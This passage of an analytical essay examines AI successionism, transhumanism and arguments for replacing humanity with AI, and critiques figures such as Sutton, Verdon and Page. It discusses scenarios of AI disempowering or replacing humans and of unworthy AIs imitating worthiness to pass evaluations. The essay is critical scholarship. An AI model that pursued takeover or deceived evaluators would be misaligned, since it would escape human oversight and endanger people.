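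*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to care. The paper exaggerates in saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a better guide to timing. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and its governments have continued to serve Norwegians. Institutions built while people still have influence can apparently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians to run it.

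People might also resist. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have repeatedly organised against technologies that threatened them. Jedlička also argues that expectations can change events. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and voters who expect to lose their influence may act before they lose it.

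This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly, but it doesn't make the process harmless, since Jedlička expects major social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Both views could be right at different times. A general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers, so resistance would have to come early.

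People might recognize human obsolescence late because its first stages are easy to miss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants gradually lead those teams away from what their human members value, people could lose influence while everyone still has a job.

Humans could lose their economic use without losing political control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and come to outnumber humans, first as consumers and then as voters. Their political power depends on being given the vote, which humans could refuse to grant. Kulveit and colleagues fear a change that would be harder to refuse, in which people keep their votes but ministers rely on AI for every decision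 those votes are supposed to influence.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people working on AI in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Humans would then lose political control but keep their moral priority, because the AI would run everything for their benefit. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under such rule, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

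### The case for replacement in premises

Losing our influence or our usefulness gives nobody a reason to want us gone. For that, someone needs a moral argument. Teslo has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, and the reasoning behind such remarks is probably something like this:

1. What ultimately matters is the amount of well-being in good lives, whoever lives them.
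2. Successors could get more well-being than humans out of the same resources.
3. Resources are limited, so successors can't use whatever keeps humans alive.
4. We should bring about as much value as possible.
5. So successors should replace us.

Suppose the world has 1,000 units of resources. A human life uses 10 units and contains 50 units of well-being, while a successor's life uses 1 and contains 80. The world can then support 100 humans with a total well-being of 5,000, or 1,000 successors with a total of 80,000. Keeping even one human lowers the total well-being by 750, because her 10 units could have supported ten successors with a total of 800, and her own life adds only 50. Someone who accepts all four premises would therefore keep no humans.

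The successors needn't have better lives than ours. If each had a well-being of only 6, a thousand of them would still have a total of 6,000, more than the humans' total. The argument would then support replacing a hundred flourishing people with a thousand beings whose lives were barely worth living. Parfit found this kind of conclusion repugnant, although he had trouble finding a theory that avoided it.

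Even strong doubt about whether successors would feel anything need not defeat the argument, either. Stewart (2024) claims in *The human biological advantage over AI* that they wouldn't, because emotion requires a central nervous system that nobody can manufacture or simulate. If he is right, premise 2 is false of machines. He shows how closely human feelings depend on the body, but not that nothing else could produce them, so the question remains open. On the original figures, a person who simply maximised expected well-being would still choose replacement whenever the chance that successors have real well-being was above one in sixteen. If that chance were one in ten, she would accept a 90 per cent risk of the empty society that Bostrom feared.

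A humanist could avoid these results by adding other values to premise 1, such as the variety of kinds of life, so that a world with some humans was better than one with none. But on the original figures, having even twenty humans would have to be worth an extra 15,000 to justify the resources they used. A humanist would do better to challenge premise 4. If people have a right not to be killed, nobody may kill them to increase the total, however large the increase.

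A transhumanist who accepts premise 4 without any such limit can't also treat the dignity of all people as inviolable. This is close to the central charge of contradiction, but it applies only to transhumanists who hold both views.

### Whether humans may favour humans

Someone who opposes replacing humans because the losers would be human may be accused of speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised this word for giving a being's interests more weight merely because of its species, which he compares to racism. Estrada's *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* uses "human supremacy" for the widely held view that ethics and public policy should privilege human interests.

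The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He agreed that the universe does not rank humans above other beings, but only because it doesn't rank anything, so there is no neutral standpoint from which our concern for one another is a mistake. Williams also thought that comparing this preference to racism fails. Racists usually feel they have to justify themselves with further claims, such as that the other race is stupid or dangerous, whereas "she is a human being" can be a complete reason for helping someone.

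Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand us well and conclude that their part of the universe would be better without us. He thought that people who took the aliens' side should be asked, "Which side are you on?" In his view, they would be treating their loyalty to other humans as a bias to correct, when it is part of what makes them moral beings.

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it serves to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is right. This is a weakness in Williams's argument, because he can explain why humans may resist the aliens but not why someone who sides with them is mistaken. Successors could also use his argument against us, since they would have their own side.

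A milder version avoids some of these problems. A mother may save her own child before two strangers without thinking that her child matters more to the universe, and humans could favour one another in the same way. But this partiality has limits, and most people would expect her to save a thousand strangers instead. In the example above, successors get sixteen times as much well-being from each unit of resources. Weighing well-being would therefore protect humans on its own only if they counted one another's well-being more than sixteen times as much as the successors', whereas a right not to be killed does not depend on that ratio.

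Transhumanists who condemn "human-racism" can't easily borrow Williams's argument. Bostrom comes closest to doing so when he writes that transhumanism need not favour posthumans over humans, because "the right way of favoring human beings" is to help them realise their ideals. His position still favours humans if the posthumans he has in mind are people who have chosen to change, but it offers no reason to welcome successors who would replace them.

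### Whether anyone would be worse off

Another objection to replacement concerns the people it would affect. Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, observes that since Parfit, bioethicists have tended to distinguish acts that benefit or harm particular people from acts that affect who will exist. Choosing one embryo over another usually affects who will exist. *Reasons and Reproduction* argues that this choice is never demonstrably better for the resulting person, because she would otherwise never have existed.

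On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Never building the thousand successors deprives none of them of anything, but if we build them and they displace us, a hundred people die. Premise 4 then fails, because the fact that a being might be happy gives us no reason to create it.

But the person-affecting view gives less protection to humanity than to the humans now alive. If everyone freely decided not to have children, neither the living nor the unborn would have a complaint. People do care about what happens after their deaths, and many would be miserable if they knew that theirs was the last generation, but this is a reason to continue humanity only while somebody minds. Once successors exist, their interests count as much as ours, so the view no longer favours us and the argument from resources applies again. Anyone who relies on the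 view therefore has reason to settle the question of replacement before building successors.

### Replacement through falling births

Bostrom also rejects maximising well-being without limit, since he wrote that "human beings are not disposable" and condemned painlessly replacing everyone alive with similar people, even if total well-being stayed the same.

This principle protects people who already exist. Suppose each generation is half the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would fall to about eight million after ten generations and to roughly one person after 33, which is about a thousand years at thirty years per generation. Nobody would have killed anyone, and each person could have had a long life and a fair chance to become posthuman. If posthumans had meanwhile taken the place of the missing humans, they would have completely replaced humanity, and Bostrom's objection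 to involuntary death would not apply.

Bostrom holds that we may prefer future people to be posthuman, which is a view about who comes next and not about killing existing people. He therefore seems to have no objection in principle to a world without humans, as long as it comes about in the right way. Many humanists would object, perhaps because they think human music, jokes and friendships are worth continuing for their own sake, even if posthumans had something better.

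Whether a fall in births is voluntary also depends on its cause. A couple who would rather travel than raise children are making a free choice. Another couple might want three children but be unable to afford a home because AI firms have bought the land, as in absolute disempowerment. The resulting decline would be involuntary even though nobody had been killed. A transhumanist who judges replacement by whether people consent to it would therefore need to protect their ability to have children as well as their lives.

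### Whether coexistence would last

Most transhumanists who welcome posthumans say that ordinary people could go on living beside them. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, calls this the coexistence view in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) and contrasts it with the replacement view, on which posthumans should take our place. Torres accepts that someone can consistently want coexistence without replacement, but finds it "totally implausible" that coexistence would last. Torres argues that once posthumans ran the world, humans would contribute nothing to science, the economy or politics, but would still use land and energy that posthumans could put to purposes they thought better. Posthumans would therefore have no reason to keep us.

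The argument needs two more premises: that posthumans would want the resources we use, and that nothing, including their own values, would stop them from taking those resources. The first is more likely to hold early on, while everyone still lives on Earth. Later, our resources could matter much less to them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so posthumans who collected the rest could leave us ours and lose almost nothing. But posthumans who were completely indifferent to us would have no reason to make even that small sacrifice, and those who accepted the case for replacement would think it wrong to waste any sunlight on us.

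The law is one possible protection for humans against posthumans. Retired people own houses that young families could put to better use, but the families don't seize them. Posthumans might likewise uphold humans' property rights because they needed such rights among themselves, especially if weaker posthumans feared losing their own property next. This protection works best while humans and posthumans share a legal order. Outsiders have often fared badly, as when the United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations because settlers wanted their land.

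Sentiment has a similarly mixed record. People protect about a sixth of the world's land, partly because they love wild places, and spend large sums on pandas, which do nothing for the economy. They have also driven many other species to extinction, usually without hating them. If posthumans cared about us as much as we care about wildlife, some humans would probably survive, perhaps on a reserve. The first posthumans might care much more, since they would have human parents and friends, but their great-grandchildren might not.

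Bargaining is less promising if all we have to offer is work. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but the weaker one may still not earn enough to live on. If Maria, the teacher from the ferry, can earn only two dollars a day in a posthuman economy, and the land and energy she needs to stay alive cost fifty, she can't support herself by working. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, because tractors and lorries made most of them not worth feeding. Maria would be safe only if she owned something valuable, and she would then depend again on the law to protect it.

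Torres (2026), *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that almost nobody wants digital beings to take over and that supporters of a handover have not thought through how the transition would go. Humans could threaten to fight, which would give them some power to bargain before a handover. But a promise from beings who will soon be far stronger gives humans little protection unless those beings will still want to keep it or something will force them to.

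The remaining protection is to ensure beforehand that our successors value human survival. They would then have a motive to spare us even if we had nothing to offer, and the motive need not be strong if sparing us took few resources. This protection would fail if their makers got the values wrong, or if the values faded over later generations, as they do in the simple models of value drift.

Torres has therefore shown that coexistence needs protection, but not that it is impossible. People who want coexistence may be too optimistic, but they don't secretly favour replacement. Their position is weakest when they also oppose the means of securing coexistence. A libertarian who wants humans and posthumans to live side by side, but rejects any authority strong enough to restrain posthumans, would have to rely mainly on the posthumans' goodwill.

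## The case for AI as humanity's successor

AI successionism is the view that AI should inherit the future even if humans die out. Its best-known supporters are computer scientists and entrepreneurs. They usually appeal to evolution, physics, or the idea that machines will be our children, rather than to total well-being, the basis of the case for replacement.

### Children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out an early version in *Mind Children* (1988). His argument runs roughly as follows.

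1. Other animals pass on information mostly through genes, but humans also pass on a vast amount through culture.
2. Machines will become able to maintain and extend that culture, and to design their own successors, without human bodies.
3. They will improve much faster than biological evolution allows, so humans won't keep up.
4. Since they will carry on our culture, we should think of them as our children and be glad that they surpass us.

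Moravec foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec calls himself "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". But Moravec also described a way for people to join their successors instead of dying out. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon moves a patient's mind into a machine bit by bit.

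Step 4 has the same weakness as Hanson's claim that AIs will be our descendants, since machines could use our culture without caring about what its makers valued.

Google co-founder Larry Page defended a similar view in 2015 while arguing with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party. The physicist Max Tegmark described the exchange in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* retells part of it from a Wall Street Journal essay. By Tegmark's account, Page thought that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk asked how Page could be sure that such minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page accused him of speciesism for thinking less of some beings because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. Torres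 quotes the "next step" phrase as Page's own, but it comes from Tegmark's summary, so it is weaker evidence of Page's view than Page's own writing would be.

The accusation of speciesism doesn't answer Musk's question, which was about what digital minds would do, not what they were made of. He could have asked the same question about a human army. Someone who rejects speciesism has to give a conscious machine's interests the same weight as similar human interests, but that doesn't give the machine a right to replace a human. Page's argument also depended on his prediction that free digital minds would behave well, and opposing prejudice doesn't make that prediction more likely to be true.

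### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, in 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession to AI is inevitable.

1. Humanity has no single authority or shared point of view that could decide the matter for everyone.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
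3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Step 4 is doubtful as a rule about people, since the cleverest humans seldom govern the rest. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees. But even if all four steps are right, they only support a prediction. Sutton accepts that machines might "displace us from existence" but still says that "we should not resist" succession, a conclusion that also requires a judgement about value.

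In a Wall Street Journal essay, David Price called people like Sutton "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton said that humans are the most interesting part of the universe now but might not always be, and that our disappearance would be all right if we really were "holding the universe back". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces the passage in which Price asks Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

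That reply answers only those who object out of reverence for a particular molecule, and few people do. Most people oppose killing everyone on Earth because they think the victims' lives matter, and a person's life could matter just as much if her body used some other chemistry.

Sutton also compares AIs with children, and asked Price whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most wouldn't, but they can do without one partly because no child can overpower society, and because police and courts restrain the adults whom children become. Children also usually take over from their parents gradually, after the parents have had their own lives. If a child killed his parents to inherit sooner, the fact that every generation gives way to the next wouldn't excuse him.

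### Verdon and the will of the universe

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, is the main theorist of effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose followers want AI to advance as fast as possible. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with thermodynamics.

1. When an outside source of energy acts on matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
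2. Life is one result of this tendency. Intelligence is another, because it helps living things find resources, and capitalism is a larger intelligence that does the same for a civilisation.
3. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations, which use more energy.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
5. Most of the available energy lies far from Earth, where biological bodies do badly, so intelligence should move into other materials.

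The post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* checks the first three steps against England's work. England starts from an earlier result, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^Δ*S*

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that the process produces, in suitable units. If Δ*S* is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. For a game of billiards, Δ*S* is so large that nobody sees the balls roll back to where they started.

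England then compares two states that a system might end up in. Other things being equal, a state is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the change that leads to it is easier to reverse, if that change dissipates more energy, or if the amount dissipated varies less between possible paths. Verdon relies on dissipation alone, but the other factors can outweigh it. Suppose a force field lets only light and heat reach a tree and the soil around it. If the tree dies, sunlight will warm the bare soil and produce about as much entropy as before. The dead tree is also closer to equilibrium, so by England's formula it is the more likely state in the long run.

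Dissipation does not predict life on planets either. Mercury's radius is 38 per cent of Earth's, so it has about 14 per cent as much area facing the Sun, but the sunlight there is roughly five to eleven times as strong. Mercury therefore receives and re-emits about as much energy as Earth, and nothing lives on it. The theory also covers only systems with an outside source of usable energy, which the universe as a whole does not appear to have. The post finds no mistake in England's derivation, but Verdon has applied it where its assumptions fail. Even where they hold, predicting whether anything would live in a place would require knowing its chemistry in detail.

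E/acc's supporters give different answers about human extinction. Torres quotes the investor Garry Tan, who says that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots, and an issue of the movement's newsletter that lists human flourishing among its core values. But Verdon has agreed that the consciousness he wants to preserve need not be human. Torres suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing. Supporters could also sincerely care about humans, but that wouldn't ensure that e/acc protects them, because the goal in Verdon's *Notes* is growth, which doesn't require humans.

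Verdon doesn't seem to think he is risking the empty society that Bostrom feared. He expects consciousness to appear in any sufficiently advanced intelligence, and says that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. He offers no evidence for this. Bostrom's scenario of uploads that outsource their thinking suggests the opposite, because unconscious modules replace conscious thought by being cheaper.

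### Faggella and the New York symposium

Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcaster, is more selective about successors. In *Joscha Bach*, he describes a series of interviews about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a worthy successor.

1. Over billions of years, living things have acquired new abilities and with them new kinds of value, from the first sensations to love and science.
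2. It is very unlikely that this process has reached its peak in us. Faggella told Price that opposable thumbs would not be the home of all moral value until the end of the universe.
3. A posthuman intelligence could be conscious and go on creating kinds of value that we can't imagine.
4. The purpose of building very powerful AI should therefore be to create such an intelligence and let it determine the future.

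On Faggella's view, a machine that conquered the galaxy but felt nothing would be a failure. His argument therefore supports delay for as long as nobody can tell a worthy machine from an unworthy one, whereas Verdon's supports haste. Faggella's guests also disagree about what the successor should be. In the interview that Faggella introduces in *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith says it should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

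Vox reported in May 2026 on a New York symposium, held in September 2025, where people's hopes differed even more widely. Its article opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, exclaiming, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" That view gives AI no claim to succeed us. The AI researcher who expected the human spirit to live on in machines accepted a successor, but apparently wanted it to inherit something from us. Vox was not neutral, since the article's subtitle calls for "a new humanism" to stop the successionists from winning.

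Because successionists want different things to survive, an objection to one of them may not apply to the others.

| | What has to survive | Attitude to human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Human culture, in machines | He expects it cheerfully, but individuals could upload themselves |
| Page, in Tegmark's account | Digital life that spreads through space | Unclear |
| Sutton | Whatever makes the universe best or most interesting | He accepts it if humans are holding the universe back |
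| Verdon | Intelligence and consciousness, in any material | His goal allows it, though some allies say they don't want it |
| Faggella | Consciousness and the growth of value | He seems to accept it if the successor is worthy |
| The researcher at the symposium | The human spirit | Unclear |

### From a trend to a duty

Even if Verdon's physics were correct and the universe did favour ever smarter civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help bring them about. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that nature also favoured a high rate of infant death, and people were right to fight it. A reader's comment under Verdon's post imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients ought to return to the soil, which is no reason for her to die even if he is right about how nutrients cycle.

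The appeal to inevitability also conflicts with the call to accelerate. If people's choices could not affect succession, they would not need to speed it up and could not delay it. Verdon urges people to accelerate and complains about those who want to slow down, so he must think that their choices make a difference.

Sutton could reply that people might be able to delay succession, with great sacrifice, but not prevent it. Delay could still be worthwhile, because billions of people could live out their lives in the meantime. People might also affect what kind of machine eventually takes over. Verdon makes a related leap when he observes that humans are probably not the final form of life. That is very likely true over millions of years, but it doesn't justify building a replacement this decade.

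Transhumanists should be especially wary of arguing from inevitability. Every human so far has died, and most people have concluded that accepting death is wiser than resisting it. Transhumanists disagree, and some pay for cryonics to resist it. If death's apparent inevitability is no reason to welcome it, the same is true of succession by AI. A transhumanist who accepts the argument in one case but not the other needs to explain the difference.

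James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects on political grounds to calling superintelligence inevitable. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his warning that people who accept such talk "stop asking whether it should be built". They then leave the decision to the few companies building it. His objection doesn't show that the prediction is false, but it is a good reason to ask for strong evidence from anyone who would profit if others believed the prediction.

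Verdon also argues that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared evolutionary change. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts our descent from apes with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Verdon's argument treats the two cases alike. But apes could be glad of the first outcome for their descendants' sake, while the chimpanzees in the second would have no descendants. Whether AIs are more like our children or more like the llamas depends on what people mean by descent, and machines that have learned from human writing seem to fall somewhere between. Still, the llama case shows that even a peaceful and morally good successor can deprive its predecessors of something they had reason to want.

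### Whether the universe can be better off

Page's "next step" and Sutton's idea of holding the universe back both suggest that the universe has a direction. Landymore objects that successionists treat humanity as expendable yet assume that intelligent beings have an important role in the cosmos. These positions are compatible, because humanity's role could be important but end once it has built its successor. However, such a role requires the universe to have a purpose. Evolution has no aim, and stars have no goals that computers could advance.

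Successionists don't need a cosmic purpose if they hold that some universes are simply better than others, but then they have to say what makes a universe better. Sutton suggests that a better universe is a more interesting one, but things are interesting only to someone. Machines might find a universe of machines interesting even if it would bore us, or they might be unable to find anything interesting.

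The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber takes comfort in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards greater complexity. Mathematicians measure one kind of complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. *Hamlet* needs a longer program, though it can exploit the regularities of English. A string of random letters has no such regularities, so by this measure it is more complex than a play of the same length. A successor that tried to maximise this kind of complexity would fill the galaxy with random strings.

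Successionists can fairly reply that their view doesn't require anyone to maximise a formula. An elderly couple might know an AI for twenty years, find it kinder and wiser than anyone else they had met, and want it to inherit their house and carry on their work. They would be judging it as people judge a friend. Someone who expects to feel that way in fifty years, without having been tricked, has some reason to take the idea of AI successors seriously now.

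This reply makes succession by some AI attractive, but it doesn't defend the succession that is likely to happen. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes that distinction in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then behave as if they had shown that the forms we will get by default are good. The couple also can't give away what belongs to their neighbours, who have not met the AI or have met it and prefer their own children.

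### How anyone could recognise a worthy successor

Faggella's view depends on telling worthy machines from unworthy ones. In an essay that Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wrote while visiting Forethought, there is a list of what to check first. The blogger wants humans to hand over most high-stakes decisions, though not their lives, to AIs that have passed these tests:

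- strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming, either from good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from study of their internal workings
- skill at moral philosophy, which professional philosophers could judge
- willingness to revise their values when they meet a good reason
- preferences that are otherwise stable
- far greater intelligence than ours
- a record of smaller successes, such as running a company, followed by a period in which humans take the big decisions in consultation with them

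These are sensible requirements, and much stricter than anything in Verdon's *Notes*, but they would still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose one in ten candidate AIs is worthy, every worthy one passes, and one in five of the unworthy ones imitates worthiness well enough to pass. Out of a hundred candidates, 10 worthy and 18 unworthy ones pass, so an AI that has passed is more likely to be unworthy than worthy. Repeating the tests won't help if the same imitators pass every time. A test that examined an AI's internal workings would be better if it caught the imitators.

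The philosophers could also judge an AI only where they could follow its reasoning. They would learn little about whether it was wiser if it agreed with them, and if it disagreed, they might be unable to tell a moral discovery from a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to ignore moral advice that conflicts with their own beliefs, and treats this as a reason to put AIs in charge. But that tendency is equally a reason to doubt that anyone could confirm the advice was good.

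The value estimates given by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog may make the gamble look better than it is. The blogger guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that an unguided future, which they expect if humans stay in control, would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1 per cent of the best. On these figures, someone who maximised expected value would choose a handover with a 2 per cent chance of the best world, even if the other 98 per cent led to nothing of value. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and suggests that humans might keep control of nearby resources while AIs took distant space. But the figures are guesses, and a reader who trusted them would see little need for the tests.

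Faggella's criterion is harder to apply, because it includes kinds of value that we can't imagine. Agar argued that a higher moral status might depend on powers we can't describe, and *Superhuman Moral Standing* adds that anyone who thinks several features matter morally has no clear reason to suppose that humans possess all of them. But if we couldn't detect such a feature, we couldn't check whether a machine had it, and a machine without it could claim to have it. If successionists define value precisely, a successor may pursue the definition to an absurd extreme, as with complexity, but if they leave it undefined, nobody can say whether a successor has achieved it.

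Vallor thinks that people who call machines superior have usually first narrowed their idea of a human being. In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, she objected to calling systems "superhuman" merely because they outperform people at tasks. The word implies that humans exist to perform tasks, and it leaves out feeling, caring and taking responsibility. In *The AI Mirror*, published the same year, she compares such systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already said and done. A face in a mirror seems to look back at us without seeing anything. If she is right, the researcher's hope at the symposium rested on mistaking a reflection of the human spirit for the spirit itself.

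Her comparison fits language models better than machines in general. Sutton doubts that imitating human text leads to real intelligence, and works on systems that learn from the results of their own actions. Such a system wouldn't be a mirror, but it would also have less of humanity in it, making it a worse candidate for carrying on our spirit.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, suggests that a wise successor, unlike a foolish one, might preserve humanity. It could expect to learn much more over time, perhaps including new reasons to keep biological life. Since it couldn't undo our extinction, it would do better to keep the choice open. An AI that killed us early would therefore have given good evidence that it wasn't worthy to succeed us, but too late for us to act on it.

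### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why people find it appealing. He thinks it relieves several kinds of discomfort. People who build AI want to think of themselves as good, but many know the arguments that it could be catastrophic. It is sad to expect to become obsolete, and worse to expect extinction. People also like to be on the winning side of history, and are used to thinking of technology as progress. Those who come to see AI as a noble successor can keep their jobs, stop grieving and regard themselves as heroes. Kulveit expects the idea to be most tempting to those who work closest to the most advanced systems.

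Kulveit's account of some people's motives is believable but would be hard to confirm. Even if successionism turns out to be most common near the leading laboratories, a supporter could say this is because the people there understand AI best. Critics of Kulveit can also explain fear of AI in the same way, by saying that those who fear it may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Neither explanation is evidence about who is right. Kulveit's account is most useful as advice to believers, who should examine an argument more carefully when it concludes that their own work is heroic.

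Kulveit also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. This seems to overlook the possibility that people might change their minds or gradually have fewer children, but it is a serious objection to going ahead now. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that few people hold successionist views but those few have great influence. If he is right, they could bring about an outcome that most people reject.

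### Whether successionists are still transhumanists

Verdon doesn't consider himself a transhumanist. His *Notes* say that e/acc has no allegiance to biology, "in contrast to transhumanism", and call it "awfully anthropocentric" to see transhumanism as the only moral path. But he misdescribes transhumanists, because Bostrom's FAQ counts uploads and wholly synthetic AIs as posthumans. He differs from them on whose good matters. Article 7 of the Declaration is about the well-being of everything that can feel, and most transhumanists gave that well-being as their reason for wanting space travel and thinking machines. Verdon wants these too, but his premises favour a civilisation for the energy it captures and uses, whether or not anyone in it is happy.

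Page's accusation of speciesism is much closer to transhumanism, because it depends on the principle that silicon minds can matter as much as ours. But a transhumanist can accept that principle and still reject human extinction. To endorse extinction, she would also need to believe that we should create as much well-being as possible, and give up the respect for everyone's dignity in article 6. The philosopher Derek Shiller does endorse it, and Torres quotes his proposal that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources.

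Losing political control is different, because it may follow from equality alone, even if nobody tries to maximise anything or thinks less of humans. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could hand over control by giving digital minds the vote. If eight billion humans shared a democracy with eight trillion conscious digital minds, humans would have 0.1 per cent of the votes. Hughes, who bases rights on personhood, would have to accept this result, limit how many such minds people may create, or explain why equal persons should not have equal votes. But humans would still have the same rights as digital minds, so a digital majority would not be entitled to kill them.

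Torres puts transhumanists and successionists on the same side, "Team Posthuman", because both look forward to a world run by posthumans. As evidence, Torres quotes Ord, who writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". But Ord's wording implies that the people who are transformed, or at least their children, will still exist afterwards, whereas Sutton accepts that they might not. This difference matters less if Weir is right that a sufficiently transformed person would be somebody else, because Ord's future would then also belong to strangers. Even then, it would matter whether the people being replaced had agreed to it.

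## Merging with AI, aligning it or stopping it

Many of the best-known people in and around the transhumanist movement don't want AI to take humanity's place, but they disagree about how to prevent it. Some want people to merge with AI. Others want to align it, so that it pursues the aims its makers or users intend, and then use it to cure ageing. A third group wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Several of these people have changed their minds, so the dates of their statements matter.

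### The case for merging

Kurzweil gives the most detailed forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that people and machines would merge by 2045, leaving the world "still human". He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he predicts that tiny robots in the brain will connect it to computers and that human intelligence will grow a millionfold.

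Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has a gloomier reason for wanting the same thing. His argument in Altman's *The Merge*, a blog post of 2017, runs roughly like this:

1. Unless we destroy ourselves first, somebody will build superhuman AI.
2. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.
3. We would do better as one team whose members care about each other.
4. So a merger is probably "our best-case scenario".

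Sam Altman wrote that unless humans merge with AI, they might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Altman defined merging loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought phones and social media had already begun it.

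Hudson (2017) objected that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring us with them. This is a serious problem for step 3. An AI that wants to dominate and expects to win has no reason to share power with us, and if it doesn't want to dominate, there is no conflict for a merger to prevent. Altman could reply that people should merge with AI before it has aims of its own, but then people's safety depends on how engineers build the AI.

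Altman was still using the word "merge" in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported. On 1 May 2026 he tweeted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) compared the tweet with his 2017 post and interpreted the tweet as an attempt to calm people who feared for their jobs. The two statements are compatible if merging just means using powerful tools. But in 2017 Altman had described AI as something like a rival species, and a tool is not a rival. Either he has changed his mind about what AI will be, or the tweet describes only what OpenAI would like to build.

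In June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, an investor in both AI and life extension, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel "struggled to answer", according to Fortune (2025). When pressed, he said yes, but added that he also wanted radical solutions, and he spoke of transhumanism's ideal of turning the natural body into an immortal one. His hesitation is only weak evidence that he would accept extinction, because someone who hopes that everyone will get an immortal body might reasonably wonder whether the result would still count as the human race.

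### Whether the human part would stay in charge

Musk founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly because of the danger from AI. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reported his view that merging was necessary to overcome an "existential threat". In August 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while an AI might manage trillions. Even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for people, he said, and would find it "like talking to a tree". Musk therefore wants implants that carry far more information. Neuralink would treat people with damaged nerves first and offer enhancement to healthy people once the risk was low.

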